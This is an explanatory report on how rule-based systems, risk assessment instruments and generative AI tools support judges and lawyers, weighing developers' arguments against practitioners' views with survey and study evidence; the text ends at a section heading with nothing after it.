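# AI decision support in courts and legal practice: its risks and benefits, and how developers and practitioners see it

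## What legal decision-support systems do

A legal decision-support system is software that informs a legal decision made by a person. Judges use these systems to find precedents, to estimate whether a defendant will return to court and, more recently, to draft parts of their orders. Lawyers use them to search a client's emails or prepare a motion. Jurors rarely use the software, but they may have to weigh its output. Developers include anyone who designs, codes, trains or sells a system. They work in companies, universities and sometimes the courts' own technical departments. Practitioners are the judges and lawyers who use a system or face its output in a case. Developers and practitioners often disagree about what software can do for the law, partly because they are talking about different software.

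### One case, from arrest to sentence

In a hypothetical case, a man robs a corner shop at knifepoint, and an hour later the police arrest a 22-year-old a few streets away. They copy his phone, which holds 40,000 messages. That is too many for a detective to read, so a search program ranks them by likely relevance and a detective reads the top few hundred. The defence lawyer runs her own search for anything that places her client elsewhere at the time of the robbery.

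Suppose a prosecutor wants to charge armed robbery for a shop robbery in which the knife stayed folded. A legal research tool finds appeal decisions on whether a folded knife is a "dangerous weapon". A program that holds the definitions of the offences could work out which one the agreed facts meet. Before the bail hearing, a court officer enters the defendant's age and record into a scoring tool, and the judge receives a sheet marked "medium risk". At trial, the jurors hear that another program matched the defendant's face to the one on the shop's camera. After they convict, the judge has a language model draft the procedural history that opens the sentencing decision, then writes the rest.

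People make every decision in this story, but software shaped the information each of them had. If the search program ranked a message supporting the alibi 9,000th, the defence lawyer may never have seen it, in which case the jury didn't either.

This report covers three main kinds of software: rule-based systems, risk assessment instruments and generative tools. It also covers search and face-matching programs, which select or produce evidence. The three main kinds work so differently that a good result for one is weak evidence that another works well.

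### Rule-based systems

A rule-based system applies legal rules that someone has written out by hand as "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion follows". A simplified rule for the robbery might run:

```
a person commits armed robbery
   if the person takes property by force or threat
   and the person carries a dangerous weapon
```

The program starts from the conclusion and works backwards. For each condition, it looks for another rule that defines the condition, then for a stored fact, and prompts the user if it finds neither. It shows the rules that led to its answer in order, so a lawyer can check each step.

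The classic example is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), in which a team at Imperial College London turned much of the 1981 act into rules of this kind. They picked the act because it was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, no court decisions had yet complicated it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. Under the first section, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect is a citizen if the father or mother was, at the time of the birth, a citizen or settled in the country. In a sample session, the user asks whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts the user for Peter's place of birth, his father's name and facts about the father's own citizenship, then reports that Peter qualifies. At any point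 the user can type "why" to see the rule behind a question, or "how" to see the reasoning behind an answer. The full translation had about 500 rules, and about 150 of them ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

The translation proceeded by trial and error. The first version used a simple relation, "x is a parent of y". Later sections of the act provide that a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and that a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. So the relation needed a date, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Exceptions were harder. A newborn found abandoned counts as a citizen unless someone shows otherwise, so the program must draw a conclusion from missing information and withdraw it if the parents turn up. The act's drafters had not provided for withdrawing it. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, calls such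 conclusions defeasible and notes that ordinary logic languages express them clumsily, which is why researchers have since designed languages with exceptions built in, such as the Japanese system PROLEG.

Some legal terms are hard to translate into a program, however good the formal language. The nationality act uses "good character" and "reasonable excuse", and the robbery rule uses "dangerous weapon". Lawyers call such terms open-textured because they leave their application to some cases undecided in advance. A loaded gun is clearly a dangerous weapon, but the words alone don't settle whether a folded knife is one. Sergot and colleagues had their program assume that the vague condition held and attach it to the answer, so that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". This makes the assumption explicit but leaves the user to judge whether it is true. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality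 Act as a logic program*, a later assessment from a research project on computational law, objects that only courts and tribunals can settle such terms with authority. A user who judges wrongly gets a wrong result even though the program's rules are correct.

A more recent system gives the user some help with the guess. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a tool for landlords and tenants in Quebec, where a landlord may end a lease if the tenant is "frequently" late with the rent and the landlord suffers serious harm as a result. The law does not define "frequently", so the program shows summaries of earlier cases, in which seven late payments in twelve months counted as frequent but two in three months did not. A landlord whose tenant was late four times in eight months must still judge whether that is frequent.

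### Risk assessment instruments

A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum. An invented one might be

score = 2m + 3p + y

where m is the number of court dates the person has missed (counting no more than two), p is 1 if the person already had a charge pending at the arrest and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 for anyone under 23. The robbery defendant is 22, has missed one date and had no charge pending. He scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 out of a possible 8. The instrument then converts the number into a category, say 0 to 2 for low, 3 to 5 for medium and 6 to 8 for high. Developers take the weights from the records of past defendants, by working out which facts went along with missed dates or new arrests, and how strongly. Commercial instruments such as COMPAS draw on far more information,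 but they too end in a number and a label.

The label on the judge's sheet does not show how often past defendants with such scores missed a court date. "Medium" might mean that 15 in 100 did, or 35 in 100, and neither rate settles whether this defendant will. The label also does not show that the developer chose where "medium" begins. If the developer had started it at 4, the judge would have seen the same man, with the same record, labelled low risk. Statistics alone cannot determine that cut-off, because it depends on how many needless detentions a court will accept to prevent one missed hearing.

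### Generative tools

A generative tool is a system built on a large language model that writes research answers, summaries or drafts. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "the defendant threatened the cashier with a", for example, "knife" gets a much higher probability than "subpoena". Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing text, and then train it further to give useful answers. Because the model generates text without looking up cases, it can produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, such as a citation to a case that no court decided.

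Many legal products first search a database of statutes and judgments, then give the model the best-matching passages along with the user's question and have it write from those passages. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* that access to real cases helps prevent invented ones, but other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to eliminate.

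When a rule-based program reaches an open-textured term such as "dangerous weapon", it stops and waits for a person to decide whether the term applies. A generative tool instead writes a fluent paragraph about folded knives, which may summarize the appeal decisions well or badly, and the reader cannot tell which from the prose.

### From logic to language models

The logical approach is the oldest in computing. Layman Allen argued in 1957 that symbolic logic could help drafters find ambiguities in their own rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built legal expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning in a narrow field. TAXMAN dealt with corporate tax, and a system by Waterman and Peterson dealt with the settlement of product liability claims. Builders of expert systems in general first had to get the knowledge from an expert, which was slow. Sergot and colleagues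 thought they avoided most of this problem because statutes are already written down. According to Westermann and Benyekhlef, Kevin Ashley's HYPO used earlier cases instead of rules, generating arguments about trade secrets from facts that had helped or hurt the claimant in those cases.

Risk scores developed separately, from tables that criminologists began making for American parole boards in the 1920s. Language models reached most judges and lawyers only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

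### Who uses what in 2026

Jaitley and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 American federal judges from a list of 1,738, and 112 replied in December 2025. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The title of the university's own summary, Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), fits the share who had ever used AI better than the share who used it at least weekly. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%; only 1.8% drafted orders, opinions or other case documents with AI. Strong feelings about AI may have made judges more or less likely to reply. Some answers were also inconsistent, as fifteen judges who had reported using one of the listed tools later ticked "I don't use AI in my work".

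Federal judges are now trying generative AI tools for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, but lawyers are further along in using AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One of these judges, Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli in Florida, used an AI tool to research a point during a hearing.

The European figures are for systems, not users. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public register of court technology. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) puts the total at 176 tools. Of the 51 added in 2025, 33 offer decision support. The new entries focus heavily on generative AI, whereas earlier ones mostly concerned general digitalisation. A copy of the register from 19 February, the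 Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), lists 70 systems under decision support and only 4 under the prediction of outcomes. The decision-support category includes both programs that summarise a file and programs that calculate a sentencing scale, and some of the tools are still pilots. According to CEPEJ, countries do not yet systematically collect data on how the tools affect justice, and there is so far no evidence that decisions have become fairer or more accurate.

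Rule-based systems are often used outside the courtroom. Grimmelmann gives the example of the French tax authority, which uses a program written in a language from 1990 to compute what each taxpayer owes under some 3,500 pages of tax code. He expects code to work well in areas of law with definite rules and poorly in those that depend on standards such as reasonableness. Thousands of people have used JusticeBot, most of them presumably without a lawyer's help.

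None of these counts measures how much American courts rely on risk assessment instruments. The twelve products named in the survey of federal judges were all research tools or chatbots, and the European register mainly covers Europe, where the EU's AI Act has banned some crime-prediction systems since February 2025.

### Advice, decisions and the people who make them

Formal rules draw a sharp line between advice and decision. Since January 2026, Spain's judicial council has allowed AI only as a support tool under real human control and has barred it from deciding cases, evaluating evidence or applying the law on its own, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*. CEPEJ knows of no court system in which software decides without any human supervision. But among the federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues, five said they used AI to "inform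 decisions" and two said they used it to "make decisions".

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they help a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and the main duties for such systems are due to apply from December 2027. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) lists over-reliance among their chief dangers. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when other information should have prevailed. Suppose the file shows that the robbery defendant missed his earlier court date because he was in hospital, which the formula doesn't take into account. A judge who reads the file but still detains him because of the "medium risk" label has shown automation bias. So has a detective who stops looking because the search program flagged nothing. Agreeing with the software isn't proof of automation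 bias, since the advice may be right and a judge who overrides it may be wrong.

The harm from bad advice depends on who receives it. Judges rule on bail, the law and usually the sentence. They can override a system's advice, and they commonly have to give reasons that a higher court can read. This offers some protection, although a judge can also write reasons to fit a score. Jurors decide the facts on the evidence the judge admits. They cannot rerun a face-matching program with a different photograph, and in most common-law trials they give no reasons, so nobody may ever find out if they trusted a match too much.

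A lawyer may use the software herself or have to challenge its output when the other side relies on it. She can open every case that a research tool cites before she files anything, and the court will expect her to have done so. To challenge the other side's software, however, she depends on what others disclose. The defence lawyer in the robbery case can cross-examine the cashier about the light in the shop. To test the face match as thoroughly, she needs to know how the program compares faces and how often it is wrong, and the developer may be the only one who can tell her.

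## The developers' case for decision support

Developers make four arguments for giving judges and lawyers decision-support software. First, people decide similar cases differently. Second, there is more law than anyone can read. Third, programmers have to write down their assumptions, so others can check them, which they can't do with a judge's hunch. Fourth, software is cheap enough to reach people who will never hire a lawyer.

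### Judges decide similar cases differently

The inconsistency argument is that similar cases should have similar outcomes, that unaided judges often fail to achieve this, and that a program gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs. The last premise is true of rule-based systems and risk scores, but not of many generative tools, which choose their words partly at random and may give different answers to the same question.

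Much of the evidence about judges comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers give judges a short invented case and vary one detail. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) describes an experiment using the case of a schoolteacher who lost his right arm after a delivery truck hit his car. Some judges read that he wanted "a significant monetary payment", and others read that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks. The 37 judges in the first group awarded $808,000 on average, and the 38 in the second awarded $2.21 million. The medians were closer, at $700,000 and $1 million, so a few very large awards explain much of the gap. Psychologists call the effect of a number on a later estimate anchoring. Low numbers can also reduce awards. In a similar case, judges who first ruled on a meritless motion that mentioned a $75,000 threshold awarded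 almost 30% less than judges who had seen no such motion.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2002), in *Judging by Heuristic*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five such illusions. The judges were as prone as other people to anchoring and to hindsight bias, the sense that a known event was predictable all along. Hindsight bias matters in negligence cases because the judge always knows about the accident. The judges did better on framing, in which people choose differently when the same option is presented as a loss instead of a gain. Framing still had a significant effect on them, according to *Inside the judicial mind*, another account of the experiment. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, report that bankruptcy judges' willingness to approve a reorganisation plan depended on whether it was described as a loss or a gain.

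The settlement experiment randomly selected which judges read about the $10 million demand, so the demand is the best explanation for the higher awards. The experiment can't show how often this happens in court, where an opposing lawyer could tell judges that the demand was a bluff and judges may have to write an opinion. Rachlinski and Wistrich concede that no study gives a usable estimate of how many real cases go wrong this way. They also think researchers have probably looked too hard for judges' failings.

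Asylum cases provide evidence from real courts. In figures published in 2007, Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, by TRAC, a research centre that publishes American court data, explains when such a comparison is fair. Comparisons between courts can mislead because courts get different mixes of cases and applicants find lawyers more easily in some courts than in others. Within one court, random assignment should give each judge roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, provided that each judge hears enough of them. TRAC notes that the immigration courts themselves say that clerks assign cases at random, and the comparison depends on that being true. The figures are strong evidence that the choice of judge matters, but they don't show which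 judge is right. Software that moved both judges to 45% would make them consistent but might leave just as many wrong decisions.

Court records can be misleading without random assignment. Rachlinski and Wistrich recount a well-known finding by Danziger and colleagues (2011) that Israeli parole judges granted about 69% of requests at the start of the day and under 20% just before lunch. The judges heard prisoners with lawyers earliest in each session, and those prisoners did twice as well as the rest, which could explain a drop that looked like the effect of hunger or fatigue.

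Trademark law offers a different kind of evidence, because judges write out their reasoning factor by factor. Most American federal courts use a list of six to ten factors to decide whether one brand name is likely to confuse another's customers. Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, coded the factors in trial court opinions from 2000 to 2004. In 192 of them, the finding on whether the marks were similar predicted the winner 90% of the time. Adding the finding on whether the goods were related raised this to 96%. Courts therefore appear to use two factors, though Rachlinski and Wistrich go too far in saying "only two". The plaintiff won all 65 cases in which the judge found that the marks were similar and that the defendant meant to confuse people.

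Beebe's design shows what judges wrote, which may differ from how they decided. He thinks they often reached a result and then adjusted the remaining factors to fit it. If they adjusted their finding on similarity too, that would partly explain the near-perfect predictions. The same problem affects Reichert's much larger study, *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont*, which used a language model to extract the findings from about 4,000 decisions of the federal trademark board. A rule that predicts confusion when both core factors favour it, and no confusion otherwise, matched the outcome in 99.5% of those decisions.

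*Trademark Confusion Simplified* (Lim, 2023) uses trademark law as a case study in how AI and psychology could make such tests less biased and less variable. Beebe's numbers also support a more favourable view of the judges, since a two-factor rule could hardly fit 96% of the opinions if the judges were deciding erratically. Beebe called the shortcut a sign of human ingenuity.

Judges can also each be consistent and still disagree with one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) covers thousands of decisions by 21 judges. For 17 of them, a short series of questions about factors such as the defendant's age and pending cases reproduced at least 85% of the judge's decisions. A model built for one judge did much worse on another's cases. But the researchers traced many of the real-world inconsistencies to gaps in information and record-keeping. Where that is the cause, a court needs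 better files, and a scoring tool that uses the same incomplete files will have the same problem.

### There is too much law to search by hand

Developers argue that the answer to a case often depends on a provision or precedent that a busy reader will miss, and that a program can go through every provision and precedent.

In *PROLEG*, Satoh gives an example of how easily this happens. Satoh, a Japanese computer scientist, went to law school to find a use for his work on logic and later passed the bar exam. In his example, Alice agrees on 1 January to buy a property from Bob for $200,000. In February Bob threatens her to make her cancel, because he wants to sell to Charlie for more. She cancels on 1 March, which she may do because she is a minor. Can Alice still demand the property?

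Under the general rule the answer is yes, because there was a valid contract. Under an exception for minors who cancel, it is no. Under an exception to that exception, for people who act under threat, it is yes again. A novice who stops after the second rule gets the wrong result without making a logical error. Satoh's program checks every exception that has been entered into it, and he suggests that it could help new lawyers avoid missing one. It contains about 2,500 rules, mostly on contracts, from Japan's civil code and supreme court.

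The program is exhaustive only within those 2,500 rules. Westermann and Benyekhlef, who built the Quebec housing tool JusticeBot, gave their legal experts a search tool that finds the 100 past cases with sentences most similar in meaning to a given legal question. The experts read these cases and choose the useful ones. This saves a lot of reading, but the search might miss the best case, and the developers left a full evaluation of it to later work.

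Finding more material also helps with some tasks more than others. Missing the rule on threats would lose Alice her case, but extra material may do harm when a judge has to weigh many facts. Beebe cites psychological experiments in which people given too much information made less accurate decisions.

### Others can check written assumptions

Judges may not know what drives their own decisions. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe research by the psychologists Ebbesen and Konečni, who asked judges how they set bail. The judges said they considered the charge, the defendant's record, ties to the community and other factors. But their decisions depended almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation, which they claimed to ignore. An appeal court reading such a judge's reasons would learn little about what caused the decision.

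A formula is easier to inspect than a judge's reasoning. Under the invented bail score described earlier, the 22-year-old robbery defendant gets 3 points and the label "medium risk". At 23, he would get 2 points and the label "low risk". Anyone with the formula can run that test in a minute and ask whether one birthday should matter so much. Testing a judge in the same way requires a hypothetical case, because a real defendant can't come before the same judge a year older and otherwise unchanged.

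Rule-based systems allow similar tests. Law graduates checked Satoh's rules against the multiple-choice questions in Japanese bar exams from 2009 to 2022. Such questions have agreed answers, which many real disputes lack. Satoh divides a civil case into three stages: finding the facts, matching them to legal concepts, and applying the rules. His program supports only the last. These tests therefore show little about whether a court would believe Alice's story or treat what Bob said to her as a threat.

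The argument also assumes that people outside the company can see the formula. Equivant, which sells the risk assessment instrument COMPAS, publishes little about how the instrument works, and outside researchers have had to reconstruct it from its results. With rule-based systems, the difficulty arises earlier, when someone translates the law into code. According to Galli and Sartor, in *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice*, coded rules reflect the choices and interpretations their writers made at the time. Developers can reply that a visible choice is easier to correct than a hidden one. Some have developed ways to make such corrections, including Catala, a programming language that keeps code next to the statute it translates, and legal debugging, a method of finding the faulty rule by asking a judge questions.

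This argument applies poorly to large language models. A company can publish all of a model's parameters, but a lawyer who read them would still not know why the model ranked one precedent above another.

### Cheap tools reach people without a lawyer

Westermann and Benyekhlef use Canadian figures to argue that decision support can improve access to justice. In a 2021 survey, people had resolved only 21% of the serious problems they had faced over the previous three years. A lawyer can cost more than the whole dispute is worth, and many people don't know that the law offers them any remedy. Once a developer has built a tool, serving another user costs almost nothing. The tool also doesn't have to meet as high a standard as one for judges, because many tenants would realistically get no help without it.

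JusticeBot is meant to show users how judges decide cases in practice. Its developers found that in bedbug cases, judges ask whether the landlord responded quickly and whether the tenant cooperated, although the legislation mentions neither, so they included both questions in the tool. It also shows landlords with late-paying tenants that some judges have ordered the tenant to pay on the first of the month instead of ending the lease. The tool doesn't predict the result of a case. Its developers had earlier trained a model to predict housing decisions and found that it performed poorly on new cases.

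Between July 2021 and May 2023, people used JusticeBot more than 20,000 times. Nearly 90% of users came from the housing tribunal's own website, so a developer without a court as a partner might reach far fewer people. In the last 60 days of that period, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords chose "Other" when the tool asked about their problem, either because it didn't cover the problem or because they couldn't find the right heading. They got little from the tool, though they spent only 30 seconds on the site on average.

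Only 35 people filled in the survey at the end. About 22 of them said they had got the information they needed to understand their situation, and 31 would recommend the tool. People who reached the end and answered were probably more satisfied than most users. The developers did not measure whether users kept their homes, recovered money or settled on better terms. The figures are a good start because they show demand for free legal information and some satisfied users, but they do not show better access to justice.

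### Developers disagree about what makes a good system

Logic programmers want rules that a lawyer can read. Satoh argues that law is a promising field for hand-written logic because it is "very difficult for neural network to produce legal explanation for judgement". A system that gives the right answer without a legal reason would fail by his standard, since a court has to justify its decision to the person who loses.

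Statisticians care more about how often the answer is right. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write that courts usually adopt risk assessment tools because they expect the software's forecasts to be "closer to the true recidivism rate" than a judge's. On this view, a developer should try many formulas and keep the one with the smallest error, even if it is hard to read. Pennsylvania's parole board has used such a program, which combines the results of many decision trees. The conflict with the logic programmers may be smaller in practice, at least for crime prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only mixed evidence that complex models predict crime better than simple formulas, possibly because the tools use few facts, such as age and criminal record.

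Vendors of generative tools offer speed. The gain can be large. Beebe's study covered 331 opinions, and Reichert's used a language model to cover about twelve times as many. Galli and Sartor report that supporters of software that predicts court decisions have similar hopes, such as "streamlining legal processes, reducing case backlogs". How much time a lawyer saves depends on how much of the output she has to check. If she must open every case the tool cites, a draft produced in a minute may still take her an afternoon to check.

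These approaches can be combined. Satoh has shown a version of PROLEG in which a neural network turns a plain description of a case into facts, and the program then applies hand-written rules to them. This makes the program easier to use, but if the network misses Bob's threat, the program will reach the wrong answer even though it applies the rules correctly.

They also learn from different data, which matters for the inconsistency argument. A program trained on past judgments learns to predict what judges would do, which Galli and Sartor stress is different from finding the correct decision. Training a model on the Miami asylum judges' rulings therefore builds their disagreement into the model. Risk assessment instruments avoid this problem by learning from what defendants did later, though courts can see whether a defendant returns only if a judge has released him.

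### From "judges err" to "this tool helps"

Even if everything the developers say about unaided judges is true, it doesn't follow that a given tool would improve judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that the argument tends to merge: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge receives its prediction as advice. Kleinberg and colleagues' (2018) simulation of bail decisions, for example, addresses the second question but not the third.

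Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, such as age and past charges. They write the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is useful information missing from the records, such as a defendant's remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness. A tool can predict more accurately than the judge because it avoids the noise, but still lack important information that the judge has.

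An invented example shows how much depends on when a judge follows the tool. A judge and a tool each predict whether 100 released defendants will return to court. They agree on 70 defendants and are right about 58 of them. They disagree on the other 30, where the tool is right about 18 and the judge about 12. Alone, the judge gets 70 right and the tool gets 76. If the judge follows the tool whenever it is right and overrides it whenever it is wrong, the judge gets 88 right. If the judge does the reverse, the total falls to 58, which is worse than the judge does alone. A court that knows only the separate scores of 70 and 76 can't tell which of these results to expect.

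The evidence on anchoring makes this more worrying, because a risk score is a number that a judge sees before deciding. If a $10 million demand can sway judges who know it is only a demand, a bad score may sway them too. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study of real sentencing by Bushway and colleagues (2012), which found that recommendations based on mistaken information influenced judges as much as accurate ones did. Judges can also ignore good advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them.

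Human error also has remedies other than software. Guthrie and colleagues suggest giving judges more time, having them write more opinions, and offering training, feedback and checklists. They also propose multifactor tests, which look less promising after Beebe's findings. A developer who wants a court to buy a tool should therefore compare judges using it with judges using a good checklist and with judges using neither.

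A tribunal could test JusticeBot by offering it to some tenants at random and seeing whether they settle or win more often than the others.

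## How judges and lawyers see the same systems

Developers mostly treat a legal decision as an answer that software can make more accurate, more consistent or cheaper. Judges and lawyers want those things too, but many also think a correct decision can be unjust, for example if no judge reasoned it through or the losing side never saw what influenced it.

Most of the evidence about judges' and lawyers' views comes from interviews and surveys. *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) describes three one-hour focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of whom sat on the Supreme Court. *Surveying Judges about artificial intelligence* (Martinho, 2024) analyses answers that 279 Portuguese judges gave in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people with experience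 of American public defence, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. These studies are good evidence of what practitioners want and fear, but they didn't test whether the fears are justified.

### Judges must do their own reasoning

One of the UK judges said judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. Another said law is practical reasoning rather than pure logic, so a judge who follows an argument to a result that looks wrong should suspect the argument.

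Suppose a roofer who carries a folded knife for work shoves a shop assistant aside and grabs a drink. If "dangerous weapon" covers folded knives, the simplified rule given earlier makes him an armed robber. A judge who finds that absurd will reconsider what the words mean. A rule-based program won't, because it has applied its rules correctly. A language model might well detect the problem, so the judges' better argument against generative tools is that somebody must be accountable for the reasoning, and software can't be.

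How much of the work judges must do themselves depends on the court. UK Supreme Court judges write their own judgments. An assistant may analyse the cases or put together a chronology, but one judge described going back to the cases and documents anyway. Solovey and colleagues contrast this with the US Supreme Court, where clerks do more of the writing. The UK judges thought AI drafts might make sense in the busier lower courts, so the principle can't require judges to write every word. A weaker version would require them to understand and accept every reason they give, but this is harder to verify from outside because the signed document doesn't show whether the judge studied the draft or skimmed it.

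Many Portuguese judges had a related worry about what Martinho calls techno-legal positivism, a system in which standard procedures settle cases with little regard for their particular circumstances. Of the judges asked whether AI would lead to this, 175 agreed and were worried, 62 agreed but weren't worried, 17 agreed and welcomed it, and 22 disagreed. Three of the four answer options were forms of agreement, which may have raised the number who agreed.

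### Finding facts involves interpreting them

A judge who mostly hears trials called finding the facts the main part of the job and put it "very much on the human side of the boundary". At a trial, finding the facts may depend on deciding who is telling the truth. An appeal judge might be glad to have software set out the facts, because another court has already found them.

In the robbery case, the cashier might remember an open knife while the defendant says it stayed folded. A program that begins its summary with "the defendant threatened the cashier with an open knife" presents the cashier's account as fact. Even "the defendant displayed a knife" might be unfair if he says it only fell out of his pocket.

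People also change their minds about what matters while they read. One of the UK judges pointed out that someone browsing through case papers comes across things that don't fit. A judge who reads only the AI's summary loses the chance to notice them, and can't tell from the summary what is missing. One of the American defenders similarly complained that, in their analysis, the tools seemed to take facts literally and miss what they meant for the weight of the evidence.

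In the Portuguese survey, judges could comment on how AI would affect legal principles such as equality or access to justice. On the judge's freedom to assess evidence, 10 of 21 comments were negative and 2 were positive, the worst balance for any of the six principles reported. On equality, positive comments outnumbered negative ones by 7 to 4. The numbers are small, but they suggest that judges distinguish between uses of AI instead of rejecting it altogether.

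### The parties must be able to answer

In an ordinary trial, each side can respond to the evidence and arguments against it. If a judge privately asks a chatbot whether a folded knife is a dangerous weapon, and the answer leaves out the leading appeal decision, the defence lawyer cannot point this out. The error may show up later in the judge's written reasons, but those may not mention the chatbot.

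A similar problem arises when a witness uses AI. The cashier might describe the robbery in a few hesitant sentences, which a language model turns into a confident page. In England, the Civil Justice Council has recommended that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). With a declaration, the defence lawyer would know to ask about the wording, but she wouldn't have the cashier's original sentences unless someone had kept them. Disclosure rules are also hard to write. One of the American defenders thought that some judges' orders to disclose generative AI were vague and unenforceable, because nobody could agree whether they covered autocorrect.

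Judges connect this right to answer with whether people accept the result. One of the UK judges spoke of the catharsis of a trial, after which the losing party can say that the hearing was fair and move on. Software could explain in writing why someone lost, perhaps more clearly than many judges do, but the judges doubted that this would do the same for the loser as having a person listen.

### Which tasks practitioners would hand over

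Practitioners often welcome software for work that comes before a decision. Of the 17 people Cheong and colleagues interviewed, 16 were eager to use AI on the evidence that prosecutors hand over, which can include many hours of recordings from police body cameras and jail phone calls. One defender described getting 12 hours of video, about 10 of which had nothing to do with the crime. Another had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. The interviewees wanted transcripts, summaries and answers to simple questions, such as when in the video the officer read the defendant his rights.

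The defender's position looks like the opposite of the trial judge's because their jobs differ. The judge has to decide what happened, while the defender is looking for something that helps her client and may never get to hour nine of the video without the software. Some public defenders in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours for each. Even an imperfect search helps the client if it finds an alibi message that nobody would otherwise have read. The defenders still planned to check the original recordings, especially as a case progressed.

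They were less enthusiastic about other uses. Eight said AI could help survey large amounts of law, but nine found current output unhelpful or unreliable. One described asking about temporary insanity in Missouri and getting a plausible answer that cited a real case, but the case didn't support it. Some used chatbots to put letters to clients into plainer language. Few wanted AI to shape the defence strategy or replace conversations with clients. One participant gave the example of a client whose father had beaten the client's mother. Telling the judge about that history could reduce a five-to-ten-year sentence to three to five years, but people rarely tell such things to a computer.

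Most participants (59%) had never used AI professionally. Besides poor output, they cited cost, office rules and, above all, confidentiality. Some receive sensitive evidence only under agreements that forbid putting it into an AI system, even to transcribe it.

The Portuguese survey split a judge's work into four stages: gathering the law, analysing the arguments, selecting the best decision and writing it up. For each stage, judges chose how much automation they thought would lead to the fairest outcome. At the writing stage, the options ranged from a judge who writes everything to software that sends its own decision to the parties, with a judge reading it only if someone appeals. For gathering the law, 21% of judges chose high or full automation, compared with about 3% for the other stages.

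The judges accepted more automation in selecting a decision than in analysing the arguments, which is hard to reconcile with Martinho's conclusion that they want deciding to remain human. Perhaps they imagined a program that suggests a decision the judge can reject. Developers describe decision support this way, but automation bias can do the most harm in this arrangement.

### Sellers and users describe different benefits

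Thiess (2024), in *Expanding and Refining a Knowledge Base of Legal AI Use Cases*, directly compared 15 providers and 9 users of legal AI tools through interviews. The providers were mainly senior managers at small companies, and the users were mainly attorneys at medium-sized and large firms. Providers named 17 uses, and users confirmed 12 of them. The other five may be little more than marketing, or the sample of nine users may have been too small to include anyone who knew of them.

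The answers about benefits show more clearly where the groups differ.

| Benefit | Providers naming it (of 15) | Users naming it (of 9) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saving time | 4 | 3 |
| Finding documents and knowledge within the firm | 2 | 2 |
| Getting to know a case or field quickly | 1 | 2 |
| Processing large numbers of documents | 0 | 3 |
| Summarising documents | 0 | 2 |
| Discovering something new in the documents | 0 | 1 |
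| Needing fewer staff | 0 | 1 |
| Publishing court decisions | 2 | 0 |
| Filtering out irrelevant documents | 1 | 0 |
| Letting lawyers set up their own automation | 1 | 0 |

Some of these differences come from how the answers were labelled. One provider's answer that its tool processed about 3,000 documents a day was counted under "reduced workload", but it is close to what three users said about large numbers of documents. Thiess also asked the two groups different questions, asking providers about the unique value of their product and users about the problem it solved. Even so, users talked mainly about getting through paperwork, and eight of the nine named some gain in efficiency. Providers more often mentioned wider aims, such as making court decisions public.

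Neither group's list includes fairer or more consistent decisions, which are central to the developers' argument about judges. This may be because most of the users were attorneys, who don't decide cases.

Developers and defence lawyers also see confidentiality differently. Seven providers had trouble getting legal data to train their systems because the most useful documents are confidential. One called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because a model needs data to perform well, but a client wants good performance before sharing any. A defence lawyer has a duty of confidentiality to a client who might go to prison if the wrong person reads the file.

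### Practitioners disagree among themselves

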